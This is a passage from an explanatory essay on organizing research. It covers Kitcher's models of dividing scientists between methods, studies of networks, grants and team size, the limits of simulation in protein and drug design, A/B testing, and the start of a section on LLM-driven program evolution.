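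China's farm reform fits the model well. In 1978, some villages in Anhui province let families farm their own plots and keep what they grew beyond a quota. Other places copied them, and within a few years the national government had adopted the system. *Coordinating Tasks in M-Form and U-Form Organisations* (Qian, Roland and Xu, 2003) applies the model to farm reform in both China and the former Soviet Union.

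In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev put regional councils in charge of most Soviet industry, but his successors brought back the ministries in 1965. The councils had tended to favor their own regions over customers elsewhere, and many Soviet factories supplied the whole country. This suggests that reorganizing industry by region isn't enough, because a region can experiment without much disruption only if it doesn't depend heavily on the others.

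The comparison between China and the Soviet Union illustrates the model but does not test it, because China was much poorer and more rural, which would have made farm reform easier to try village by village under almost any system. The model mainly concerns changes in how people organize work, so it is weaker evidence about inventing new machines or medicines.

### Clear goals and goals that someone has to find

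Central direction has done best where officials could state the goal in a sentence and check whether they had reached it. They could test a bomb by detonating it, and a vaccine by comparing how many people fell ill with and without it. Civilian planners had no such test for what people would want to buy. This would explain why socialist economies did better with weapons than with consumer goods, although they also gave weapons more money and attention.

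The history of hybrid corn is a problem for this explanation. Breeders in the late nineteenth century wanted higher-yielding corn, and they could test it by weighing the harvest. Several had tried inbreeding to get a predictable strain but, as Nelson recounts, abandoned the method because inbred plants became weaker and less productive. The geneticist George Harrison Shull kept inbreeding corn because he wanted pure strains for his experiments. When he crossed two of his sickly strains, the offspring were vigorous and predictable.

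The breeders had a clear goal and a clear test, but the test led them away from the answer, much as the straight-line distance misled robots in Lehman and Stanley's maze. The bomb's designers were better placed because physicists already had good reasons to expect at least one of a few known approaches to work. A director with a clear goal therefore also needs some knowledge of how to reach it. Without that knowledge, she would do well to fund research with no obvious connection to the goal, though such research is hard to justify to whoever supplies the money.

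### Bell Labs and the decree of 1956

Bell Labs funded research without a precise goal. It belonged to AT&T, which controlled 98% of America's long-distance telephone facilities. When AT&T founded it in 1925, nobody knew which sciences would help with telephones, so the company paid for basic research in a wide range of them. The laboratory's scientists later produced the transistor, the solar cell and information theory. A single owner can evidently support such a wide search, at least if it has a secure income and gives its researchers freedom.

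Bell was less successful at using what it found. In 1934, federal investigators reported that it owned or controlled 9,255 patents but actively used only 4,225 of the inventions. In 1956, it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge and to stay out of industries other than telecommunications. The settlement opened up 7,820 patents. More than half of Bell's patents had their main use outside telecommunications.

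In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) measured other companies' use of these patents by counting how often their later patents cited them. Over the next five years, these citations rose by 17%, or about 1,000 in total. Citations from start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32%, compared with only about 6% for large, old companies. In the version published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other owners, which helps to rule out a general rise in innovation as the cause.

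Citations are an imperfect measure, because inventors may have been more willing to admit building on Bell's work once it was free. But total patents also rose by 25% in the fields the decree affected, compared with similar fields, so the change probably went beyond citations.

Almost all of the increase came in fields other than telecommunications equipment. Bell's telephone companies still bought their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so an outsider with a better telephone had almost no one to sell it to. In other fields, newcomers could use Bell's knowledge to make products for customers who were free to buy them. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, believed that the antitrust case had allowed the independent semiconductor industry to start.

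Bell built less on its own patents after the decree and shifted its research towards telecommunications, but other companies' gains outweighed the loss. Watzinger and colleagues think Bell cut its research so little because regulators allowed it a set rate of return on its investments. A company that depended on income from its patents might have done much less research if it had expected to license them for free.

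## Should research effort be spread across approaches or concentrated on the best one?

Scientists who can choose their own methods may all choose the same one. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it or guess and build models. They all agree that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. But only model-building could have revealed this structure, so they never find it.

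Kitcher, a philosopher of science, worked out when a community like this should split. If *n* scientists use a method, its chance of success is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here *p* is the method's ceiling, the chance it would have with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly it responds to extra people. Each scientist who joins adds less than the one before. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumed that the two methods can't both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the methods' separate chances. With *N* scientists in all, the number who should use the first method is

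n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 30 chemists, *k* is 0.1, and the ceilings are 60% for X-rays and 30% for models:

| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists building models | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 57% |
| 24 | 6 | 68% |
| 18 | 12 | 71% |

The best split is 18 chemists on X-rays and 12 on model-building. Moving the 12 model-builders to X-rays would raise that method's chance of success by only 7 percentage points, whereas they add 21 points by building models. Putting all 30 chemists on X-rays would be best only if the maximum chance of success with X-rays were about 20 times the maximum with models. With only five chemists, all five should use X-rays, because the better method would still be far from its maximum.

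A chemist can build models while believing that X-rays are more promising. Kitcher gives the example of continental drift, which Alfred Wegener proposed early in the twentieth century. By the 1920s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thought their persistence was good for geology. He also thought it was no bad thing that Joseph Priestley kept defending the phlogiston theory of burning after almost every other chemist had given it up, even though the theory was wrong.

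Kitcher made a similar calculation for rival theories. Suppose one theory has a 55% chance of being true and its rival 45%. If everyone works on the likelier theory, they gain 100 if it is true and lose 100 if it is false, for an expected gain of 10. If they split, with enough people on each theory, the true one has a 50% chance of overcoming its current problems. That would settle the dispute and be worth 60, so the expected gain is 30. He assumed that a false theory never overcomes its problems, which he admitted was very optimistic.

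### Can ambition produce a useful split?

Kitcher's scientists don't need a director to split them between methods. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. When all 30 chemists use X-rays, each has a 1.9% chance of winning. If just one switched to models, that chemist would have a 2.9% chance, so some will switch. They stop when 24 use X-rays and 6 use models, because nobody can then gain by changing method. As a group, chemists who care only about the prize have a 68% chance of finding the structure, compared with 57% if they all chose the method most likely to succeed.

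Too many researchers still work on X-rays, because most of a newcomer's chance of winning the prize comes from reducing her colleagues' chances. Dasgupta and Maskin's rival firms likewise chose projects that were too similar.

Scientists have long given most or all of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close others were. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens explained this rule as a way of dividing resources among research programmes to benefit society as much as possible. A second discovery usually adds little, so rewarding it would attract people to work that society hardly needs. Under the priority rule, a scientist has to consider whether her programme is likely to succeed and how much her work would add to it.

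These models assume that scientists know a great deal. Kitcher's prize-seekers know each method's chance of success and how many colleagues are using it. The philosopher Michael Weisberg reports on his project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models and got qualitatively different behaviour. They concluded that the models can't support the claim that the priority rule ensures the best division of labour.

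The priority rule also gives scientists little reason to check one another's work. *Novelty vs. Replicability* (Romero 2017) argues that Strevens's defence of the rule relies on strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated. If a published result may well be wrong, the second laboratory to obtain it makes a valuable contribution, but the rule gives it almost no credit.

### Should researchers see each other's results?

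A community can also abandon a good approach because of unlucky early results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this danger in 2007 and 2010, and *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) later tested how far his results held. In the model, doctors have an old drug that works half the time and a new one that works either slightly more or slightly less often. Each doctor prescribes the drug she thinks is better, then updates her opinion using her own results and those of colleagues she is in touch with. Prescribing the old drug gives no information about the new one, so if the new drug is better but every doctor gives up on it, nobody will find out.

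Zollman compared a network in which every doctor sees everyone's results with sparser ones, such as a ring in which each sees only two neighbours' results. The fully connected doctors agreed sooner, but those in the ring were more likely to agree on the better drug. When everyone is connected, one unlucky batch of results can lead them all to stop using the new drug. In a ring, the same batch reaches only three doctors, and others go on testing the drug.

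The ring's advantage depends on how hard the problem is. Zollman set the better drug's success rate at 50.1%. A doctor who gives it to 1,000 patients will see fewer than 500 successes about 46% of the time, and she will take this as evidence against the drug. At a success rate of 52.5%, this happens only about 5% of the time. Rosenstock and colleagues ran at least 10,000 simulations for each setting and found that, with ten doctors, the ring's advantage was under 2 percentage points at a success rate of 51% and disappeared at 52.5%.

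The ring's advantage in accuracy also shrank as the community grew. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1%, the fully connected network found the better drug in 99.12% of simulations, after an average of 20 rounds. The ring found it every time, but took 1,977 rounds.

Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that sparse networks help only when there are few researchers, small batches of data and little difference between the options. They also noted that it would be odd to restrict data sharing just when data are scarce. A community could instead have some members keep testing both drugs, or demand more evidence before dropping one. Zollman found that stubborn doctors can preserve variety as well as poor communication can. When he combined stubbornness with poor communication, the doctors never agreed, so they need variety only for a time.

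A single research director could keep an unlucky result from discouraging everyone by telling some teams to keep going whatever the others find. This weakens one argument for independent rivals, which is that secrecy between firms can have the same effect.

### Copying on rugged problems

Zollman's doctors choose between two options, whereas David Lazer and Allan Friedman's 2007 simulation used problems with many possible solutions, including many that were not the best but that no small change could improve. People copied the best solution among their contacts if it was better than their own, and otherwise tried small changes to their own. Fully connected groups did worse in the long run than groups in which each person could see only a few neighbours, because everyone in a fully connected group soon copied the same mediocre solution.

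In *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported 256 web experiments in which groups of 16 people worked on a complex problem and shared information through different networks. Groups did better when good solutions could spread quickly, even on a type of problem that was supposed to favour slow communication.

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, reproduced both results by changing whom people copy. They simulated groups of 100 people on landscapes from Kauffman's NK model, where each solution had 15 parts that each depended on seven others. Each person looked at three contacts' solutions and considered either the best or the most common one, depending on the group. People switched only if that solution was better than their own, and otherwise tried changing one part.

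When people copied the best solution, slow networks did better because they kept the group from converging too quickly. When people copied the most common solution, they explored for longer, and fast networks did better because they helped the good solutions spread. Copying the most common solution was also the better strategy in every network that Barkoczi and Galesic tried on these landscapes. Mason and Watts's participants seem to have used something like it, since they were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their contacts shared.

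Slow networks again did better in an experiment with 180 people trained in statistics. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran eight trials, each with a different problem. In one trial, participants had to predict a company's weekly sales by choosing which of 14 variables to include, giving 16,384 possible models. Two groups worked on each problem from identical starting points. In one group, everyone was connected but saw only the four best solutions, and in the other, each person saw four neighbours' solutions.

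After the first round, the average solution was 69% better in the fully connected groups than in the sparse ones. By the end of the fifteenth round, the sparse group had found the better solution in all eight trials, and its best solution was 20% better on average. Only sparse groups found the best possible solution, which they did in four trials. Both kinds of group explored equally often, but people in the sparse groups explored from more varied starting points.

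The experiment's rules partly explain this result. Participants could change only one variable at a time, and when a change made their model worse, the software restored the earlier one. Once no single change would improve a participant's model, the only way to reach a better one was by copying. The experiment is therefore good evidence about groups under pressure to improve at every step, but weaker evidence about groups that can try something worse for a while.

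Research involves more than copying solutions. *Copy or collaborate?*, a 2025 simulation study, found that the best network also depends on how often people work together instead of copying one another. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) tested 16-person networks and found that tight clusters led people to gather more varied information but propose less varied theories. Zollman (2025) reviewed this research and concluded that there is no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members come to believe.

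### Evidence from grants, teams and replication

Funders decide how widely to spread their money. In *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013), Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie studied university researchers in three fields who had grants from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. They measured each researcher's impact over four years by the number of articles, the citations to them, the citations to the most-cited one, and the number that were highly cited. Researchers with more money had only slightly more impact, and impact per dollar was lower for those with large grants. Researchers whose funding increased did not reliably do better afterwards.

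Reviewers presumably give larger grants to people they expect to do well, which should have made large grants look more effective than they were. Fortin and Currie's finding is therefore fairly strong evidence of diminishing returns within the range of grants they studied. The finding doesn't cover projects that need a very expensive machine, and citations can miss work whose importance emerges later.

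How a funder treats failure may matter as much as how many people it funds. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared 73 scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with 393 similarly accomplished life scientists. Most of the comparison group relied on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which usually fund a specific project for a few years. HHMI funds a person for five years, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first renewal.

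Based on the comparison, the HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. They also had more flops, as one would expect if they were taking more risks. Azoulay and his colleagues could not assign the funding at random, so HHMI may have spotted promise that was not captured in their measures. HHMI also gives generous support to a small elite, so its record is evidence for patience and freedom but not for dividing money equally among everyone.

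Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied research team size in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019), using more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They scored each paper by how later work cited it. A later paper raises the score if it cites the scored paper but none of its references, because the scored paper then seems to have replaced earlier work, and lowers the score if it cites both. If six later papers cite only the scored paper, two cite both and two cite only its references, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4.

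As teams grew from one person to 50, their papers fell by about 70 percentiles on this measure, their patents by 30 and their software by 50. Large teams more often built on recent, popular ideas. Wu and his colleagues concluded that science needs both small and large teams. The score is a rough guide to originality, since a paper with a long reference list gives later authors more chances to cite one of its references alongside it.

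Concentration can also make findings less reliable. In *Centralized Scientific Communities Are Less Likely to Generate Replicable Results* (2019), Valentin Danchev, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans checked 51,292 published claims about how drugs affect genes against a large set of automated experiments. Claims from a single paper replicated 19% more often than chance, and claims from several papers 45.5% more often. Among the 2,493 claims with at least two published findings, those from centralized communities, whose papers shared authors and used similar methods, replicated less often than those from decentralized ones.

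Papers that share authors and methods are correlated, so many of them may amount to only a few independent tests. But the automated experiments also had errors, and the study covers only one kind of biological claim.

### The case for concentration

Some research is impossible on a small scale. Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015 with two observatories whose arms are each four kilometres long, and a hundred groups with a hundredth of the money each could not have done it. Large projects can still include independent checks. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, has two general-purpose detectors of different designs, run by separate teams, and both teams found the Higgs boson in 2012.

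Kitcher allowed for this with a second formula, in which a method's chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly once enough people have joined, and then slowly again as it nears its maximum. If a method has a fraction *x* of the people it needs to reach that maximum, its chance of success is the maximum multiplied by 3x² − 2x³.

With the same 30 chemists and the same ceilings of 60% and 30%, putting everyone on X-rays gives a 60% chance of success if *M* is 30, while an even split gives only 45%. If *M* is 9, a split of 20 and 10 staffs both methods fully and gives a 90% chance.

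Ambitious individuals may fail to reach that better split. When everyone uses X-rays, each chemist has a 2% chance of the prize, and a chemist who switched to building models alone would have only about 1%. If three switched together, each would have a 2.6% chance, and others would follow until 20 chemists used X-rays and 10 built models. Kitcher concluded that laboratory directors who can move several people at once may make a community more flexible. Keeping several approaches alive may therefore require some central direction within each laboratory.

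Concentration also makes more sense if funders can tell which projects will succeed. Danielle Li and Leila Agha's *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015) examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. After controlling for applicants' past records, they found that a peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. Reviewers evidently found useful information in the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' records.

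Reviewers were less good at ranking the strongest proposals. Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the same data in 2016, looking only at grants with scores in the top 20%, and found that the scores predicted productivity poorly. Reviewers often have to choose among proposals in this range. Neither study has results for proposals that the NIH rejected.

Even with accurate scores for each proposal, a funder wouldn't know which combination to fund, since the top 30 might all depend on the same method.

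### Do AI tools narrow what scientists study?

A popular new tool could draw many scientists towards the same problems. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), looked for this in 41.3 million research papers. The papers date from 1980 to 2025, according to Physics World, and cover biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics. The researchers used a language model to identify papers whose authors had used AI. Checked against experts' labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 would mean it missed none of these papers and wrongly included no others.

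Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.85 times as many citations and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics scientists studied and a 22% fall in their engagement with one another's work (University of Chicago, *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*). Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards areas that already have plenty of data.

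The figures for individuals probably overstate the tools' effect, because productive and well-funded scientists may adopt them sooner. That is less likely to explain the narrowing, though scientists in data-rich fields would also have had more use for AI from the start. A fall of under 5% is modest, and some of the topics that scientists dropped may not have been worth studying. Most of the papers also predate today's AI systems, which can do much more of a research project than earlier tools.

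The narrowing would resemble Kitcher's problem if AI caused it, because each scientist gains by choosing questions that the new tools can answer quickly, and few have a reason to take up other questions. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist and journalist Tim Requarth cites the study while criticizing funders and policymakers who expect AI simply to speed up science. He borrows a comparison from another analysis, that using AI this way is like widening a road when a tollbooth is causing the queue. For example, in a field with little data, faster analysis won't help much until someone pays to collect more.

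## How far can simulation replace trials in the world?

Faster analysis saves the most when it replaces a slow or expensive experiment. Suppose a firm has 1,000 possible designs, of which ten work, and a simulator that passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The simulator passes 108 designs, nine of which work. By testing only those, the firm needs 12 real tests per success instead of 100, but it misses one good design.

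If the firm ran the same simulator on a million designs, it would have a longer list to test but would still need 12 tests per success. Adding a second simulator would reduce that number, unless it made the same mistakes as the first. If the two simulators' mistakes were independent, only about 18 designs would pass both, eight of them good, and the firm would need just over two tests per success.

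Suppose the first simulator wrongly models a feature shared by 50 of the 1,000 designs, including five of the ten good ones, and so rejects all 50. It flags about 99 of the others, including four or five good ones, so the firm needs about 22 tests per success. That is still much better than testing blindly, but the firm will never find the five good designs with the feature, however many simulations it runs. A simulator that made no other mistakes would flag only the other five good designs. All five would work, so the firm could not tell from its test results that the simulator had rejected any good designs.

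### Designing proteins

Protein engineers have recently come to rely much less on trials and much more on prediction. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order determines how it folds and what it can do. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 100 has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences.

Directed evolution, the older method, needs no theory of how a protein works. Researchers make random changes to a gene, put the altered copies into cells, measure the proteins the cells produce, and start the next round from the best. *Protein engineering* (Ai, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method works very well on smooth fitness landscapes but often ends at a local peak on rugged ones. Even the largest laboratory collections, with 10¹³ or more variants, cover almost none of the possible sequences.

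Computational design starts from the protein's intended function. To make a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target, engineers generate a shape that fits part of the target and then look for a sequence likely to fold into that shape. They check each design with a structure predictor such as AlphaFold2 and test only the best in a laboratory. These predictors are trained on decades of measured structures, which makes them internal selectors of the kind Campbell described.

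Until recently, most protein designs that passed computational checks failed in the laboratory. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* gives a success rate for earlier, physics-based methods of generally below 1%, and below 0.01% for some targets. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues, 2025) reported rates of 10% to 100%, depending on the target. BindCraft works backwards through AlphaFold2, adjusting a sequence step by step to improve its predicted fit.

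Results from 2026 vary just as widely. In *ProteoCraft*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed binders for PD-L1, a protein that many cancer drugs target. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) describes a campaign against GM2A, a protein for which nobody had reported a designed binder. Anthropic, an AI company, had its Claude models research 16 targets, run open-source design software and deliver 30 ranked designs for each. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs and got usable measurements for 15 of the targets.

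| Target | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| PD-L1 | 35 | 29 (83%) |
| Anthropic's 15 targets | 1,320 | 354 (27%) |
| GM2A | 89 | 6 (6.7%), counting only the stronger binders |

At Anthropic's rate, a success takes about four laboratory tests, compared with more than a hundred for the earlier methods. The comparison is rough because the targets and the thresholds for what counts as binding differ. PD-L1 is also a favourable case because a predictor has plenty of examples to learn from. *BoltzGen* (Stark, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) counts 37 published structures of it attached to another protein.

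An earlier campaign against GM2A tested 30 designs and found no binders. A method with a 6.7% success rate would also find nothing in 30 tests about 12% of the time, so this result doesn't prove that the newer method is better. Chance is a much less likely explanation for Anthropic's one complete failure among the 15 targets. If each design had an independent 27% chance of binding, 30 designs would all fail less than once in 10,000 times. The designs for a difficult target probably fail together, so making more of them in the same way may not help.

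Stark and colleagues tested whether design works on unfamiliar targets. They chose nine proteins unlike any that researchers had seen in a bound structure, and tried 15 designs against each. They found strong binders for six of the nine. They then repeated the test with nanobodies, small antibody fragments that are harder to design, and again succeeded on six.

They also discovered by accident how much simulated selection contributes. An earlier version of their program ranked designs almost at random because of a flaw, and none of the designs it selected bound in laboratory tests. After fixing the flaw, they generated 60,000 nanobodies for each of two targets and tested the seven ranked highest for each. One bound the first target, and all seven bound the second. The two versions may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that choosing among designs matters as much as generating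 them.

Binding is simpler than speeding up a chemical reaction, as enzymes do. An enzyme has to hold the reacting molecules in exactly the right position and often move as they change. Ai and colleagues report that calculation can now improve a designed enzyme about as much as the early rounds of directed evolution, and in one case it raised efficiency 100- to 250-fold. But designed enzymes are still generally less active than those improved by extensive directed evolution, and they fall short of natural ones. The design programs largely leave out the enzyme's movement.

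### Testing drugs on patients and ideas on users

A binder that holds its target in a laboratory may still be useless as a medicine. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports a count by Jayatunga and colleagues, who followed drugs from AI-focused biotechnology companies through clinical trials. In Phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 drugs (about 87%) succeeded. In Phase II, which tests whether a drug helps patients, four of ten succeeded. Historically, about half of all drugs have passed Phase I and about 40% have passed Phase II, according to ProMarket.

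*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that passing Phase I depends mostly on the molecule, and software can predict many of a molecule's properties. Passing Phase II depends on whether blocking the target protein relieves the disease. A model of the molecule can't show this, so even a well-designed drug will fail if it acts on the wrong protein.

The Phase I result may overstate the software's benefit, however. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, critics point out that most AI projects work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. The Phase II sample is so small that four successes in ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. If both rates held up, 35 of every 100 drugs would pass both phases instead of 20, a useful gain, though most would still fail.

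Later reviews still rely on this count, which covers trials up to the end of 2023. The most advanced AI-designed drug is rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 71 patients tolerated it well in a Phase II trial and improved more at higher doses. The drug has since entered Phase III, the large trial that comes before approval. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) found that, as of October 2026, US regulators had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI.

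Software companies can test their predictions much faster. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows some users the current version of its website and others a new version, then compares what they do. Kohavi, Tang and Xu, in *Introduction and Motivation*, list Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Netflix among the heavy users of the method. Teams generally build a feature because they expect it to help, so the results show how accurate those expectations are.

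Predictions made without a trial are often wrong about which ideas will work. Dmitriev (2016) reported that about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft made a statistically significant improvement, a third made no significant difference and a third did harm. The reported success rate at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was lower still (Bing, 2013). GrowthBook's *Designing AB Testing Experiments for Long Term Growth* lists success rates of 15% for Bing and 10% for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix. According to AB Tasty's *1000 Experiments Club*, 20 of 250 ideas for improving search at Airbnb succeeded, but together those 20 raised the share of visitors who booked by 6%.

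Experts can also undervalue good ideas. A change to the way Bing displayed advertisements raised its revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, but nobody recognized its value until it was tested. A company that tested only its managers' favorite ideas might never have found out, just as the firm with the simulator never finds the designs it wrongly rejects.

Experts can know something about users and still have success rates this low. Bing's engineers had already made many of the obvious improvements, so the remaining ideas were harder to judge. GrowthBook attributes Microsoft's higher rate partly to the work its teams did on ideas before testing them. The teams relied mainly on judgment, so a model trained on thousands of past tests might predict better than they did.

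Trials in the world can also give wrong results. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work. Its tests detect 80% of those and wrongly report an improvement for 2.5% of the rest. The company will see about 102 apparent successes, of which about 22 are false. This matches the 22% false-positive risk GrowthBook gives for companies with a 10% success rate. It is therefore often worth repeating a test that shows an improvement.

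### Five reasons why simulations fail

The simplest reason a simulation fails to replace trials is that its model is wrong. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, Cutts, Coller and colleagues at Google (2026) checked 12 computer-generated scores against laboratory results for 1,441 aptamers, short strands of DNA designed to bind to a protein. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, ten of the 12 fell between 0.36 and 0.52. The other two, which measured how well the DNA would fold, reached 0.73 and 0.76, even though they took no account of the target protein.

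More computing power doesn't correct a wrong model. If a simulator underestimates drag, simulating a million wings won't fix the error. Wu and colleagues warn that direct optimization can exploit a predictor's flaws. They used the predictor's gradients, which indicate the changes most likely to raise the score, only for suggesting new sequences. They then scored each sequence with a separate, complete run of the predictor and checked their designs with other software.

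Checking a model's predictions with other software does not always provide an independent test. Ai and colleagues note that programs for predicting how proteins fit together were trained mostly on the same public database, which contains too many stable, soluble proteins and too few flexible ones. These programs may therefore make errors about the same proteins. A more intelligent designer could notice where the model conflicts with existing data, but if nobody has measured the relevant proteins, someone will have to run an experiment.

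A correct model can also fail because small errors grow. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless after about ten days, when the error is about 1,000 times its original size. Each thousandfold improvement in the precision of the initial measurements would then extend the forecast by only another ten days. Faster computers can reduce rounding errors, but they can't make up for missing measurements.

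Unpredictable details matter less when a designer needs only an average. Engineers can predict a wing's average lift even though the swirls of air behind it are unpredictable in detail, so they can predict an aircraft's fuel consumption without predicting every gust it will meet. It is much harder to predict which of two similar start-ups will dominate an industry if the outcome depends on a chance meeting with an investor.

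Some processes are what the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can learn the result without working through every step. Many computer programs appear to be like this, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Simulation can still replace a trial when each simulated step is quicker or cheaper than the real one. But a simulated step may be neither, because the memory needed to simulate interacting quantum particles exactly on an ordinary computer can double with each particle added. For 300 of the simplest particles, the computer would have to store more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

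Faster machines help here, though sometimes they add only a few particles to what can be simulated. Intelligence can help much more when there is a shortcut that nobody has found. AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's final shape from patterns in known proteins, without following each movement as the chain folds. Before such programs succeeded, someone might easily have concluded that only a detailed simulation could do this. So a problem that seems to have no shortcut may have one, but when there is none, even a far more intelligent designer has to go through all the steps.

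A designer also needs to know what people want. Bing's engineers could calculate exactly how a new page would look, but not whether users would prefer it. Designers who can better predict preferences from past behaviour will need fewer tests, so as models improve, fewer designs should fail because users don't want them. The improvement will be smallest for products unlike anything people have used, because no one has yet reacted to them. Hayek's followers would add that some preferences form only through trade.

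Finally, a prediction can change what it predicts. If an app forecasts that one of two roads will be clear, and every driver believes it, that road will jam. The app's designers can sometimes solve this with a forecast that stays true when people act on it, such as equal journey times on both roads. That won't work against someone who gains by making the prediction fail. A firm may calculate that a price of $90 will undercut a rival's $100, but if the rival works out the plan, it can charge $89.

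More intelligence helps a firm predict less capable rivals, but the advantage shrinks when those rivals become more intelligent too. Even opponents that cannot think can adapt. Bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic because the drug kills the susceptible ones, so a drug that worked when it left the laboratory may later stop working.

### Learning from each trial

An optimist can reply that testing can correct a wrong model. In the opening example, suppose an engineer suspects that the simulator is mistaken about the shared feature and tests 20 of the 50 designs that have it. She has a 93% chance of finding at least one that works. If one works, she can correct the simulator, which will improve this search and every later one. A few apparently wasteful tests could therefore be worth more than the designs they find.

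However, she has to test designs that the simulator rejects, because she will never learn about the feature if she tests only those it recommends. If she doesn't know which feature to suspect, she will have to choose at random from all 901 rejected designs and can expect to need about 164 tests per success. Managers may find that hard to approve when the recommended designs need only 22 tests per success.

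Cutts and colleagues' experiment gives the optimist good evidence. Their AI agents designed about 1,000 aptamers per round, received the laboratory results and designed the next round. They worked on two proteins, thrombin, which helps blood to clot, and myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. The share of new designs that bound successfully changed as follows:

| Target | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
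|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombin | 0% | 26% | 42% |
| Myoglobin | 10% | 4% | 34% |

For thrombin, the first designs failed because the aptamers stuck to the extra stretches of DNA that the laboratory attaches for copying, so the agents redesigned the strands to prevent this. For myoglobin, the agents pursued a folded shape in the second round that looked promising but stuck to almost anything. In a cross-check, only 19% of the second-round binders attached to myoglobin alone, down from 75%. The agents identified the shape as the cause and largely abandoned it, and the figure recovered to 72%.

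The laboratory results clearly helped, but they may not explain the whole improvement, because the researchers also replaced the agents' original system with a more specialized one after the first round. They did not run a conventional search on the same budget for comparison. The strongest thrombin binders they measured individually came from patterns already in the literature, while the entirely new ones bound much more weakly.

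Directed evolution, which relies on blind variation, could supply similar lessons on a larger scale. Ai and colleagues expect laboratories that evolve proteins continuously to produce large amounts of data for retraining design programs, including data on proteins unlike those the programs were trained on. The retraining would improve the models that engineers use to avoid blind variation.

How quickly a model can learn depends on how quickly the trials finish. A round of aptamer tests took about ten days and cost roughly $3 per design. Cutts and colleagues estimate that a round of protein tests takes three to six weeks. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* quotes an average of 10.8 years for a cancer drug's three phases of trials. Running more drug trials at once would give a model more data from each round, but researchers would still have to wait for the patients'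 results.

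## Do AI systems that evolve programs and rewrite themselves need a population of variants?

A computer can often test a program in seconds, so researchers can run thousands of rounds of variation and selection in a day, using a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write the variants. The designers of the best-known systems gave them large, varied populations of programs because they expected that an inferior program might lead to a better one. In later experiments, much simpler searches often did as well as such systems on the same budget.

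### How the loop works

Most of these systems repeat four steps:

1. Pick a parent from the programs stored so far.
2. Ask an LLM to improve it, often showing the LLM the parent's score and a few other programs.
3. Run the new program and score it with an evaluator.
4. Store the program with its score, and return to step 1.

One standard problem is to fit 26 non-overlapping circles inside a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The LLM writes a program that outputs the position and size of each circle, and the evaluator checks for overlaps and adds up the radii.

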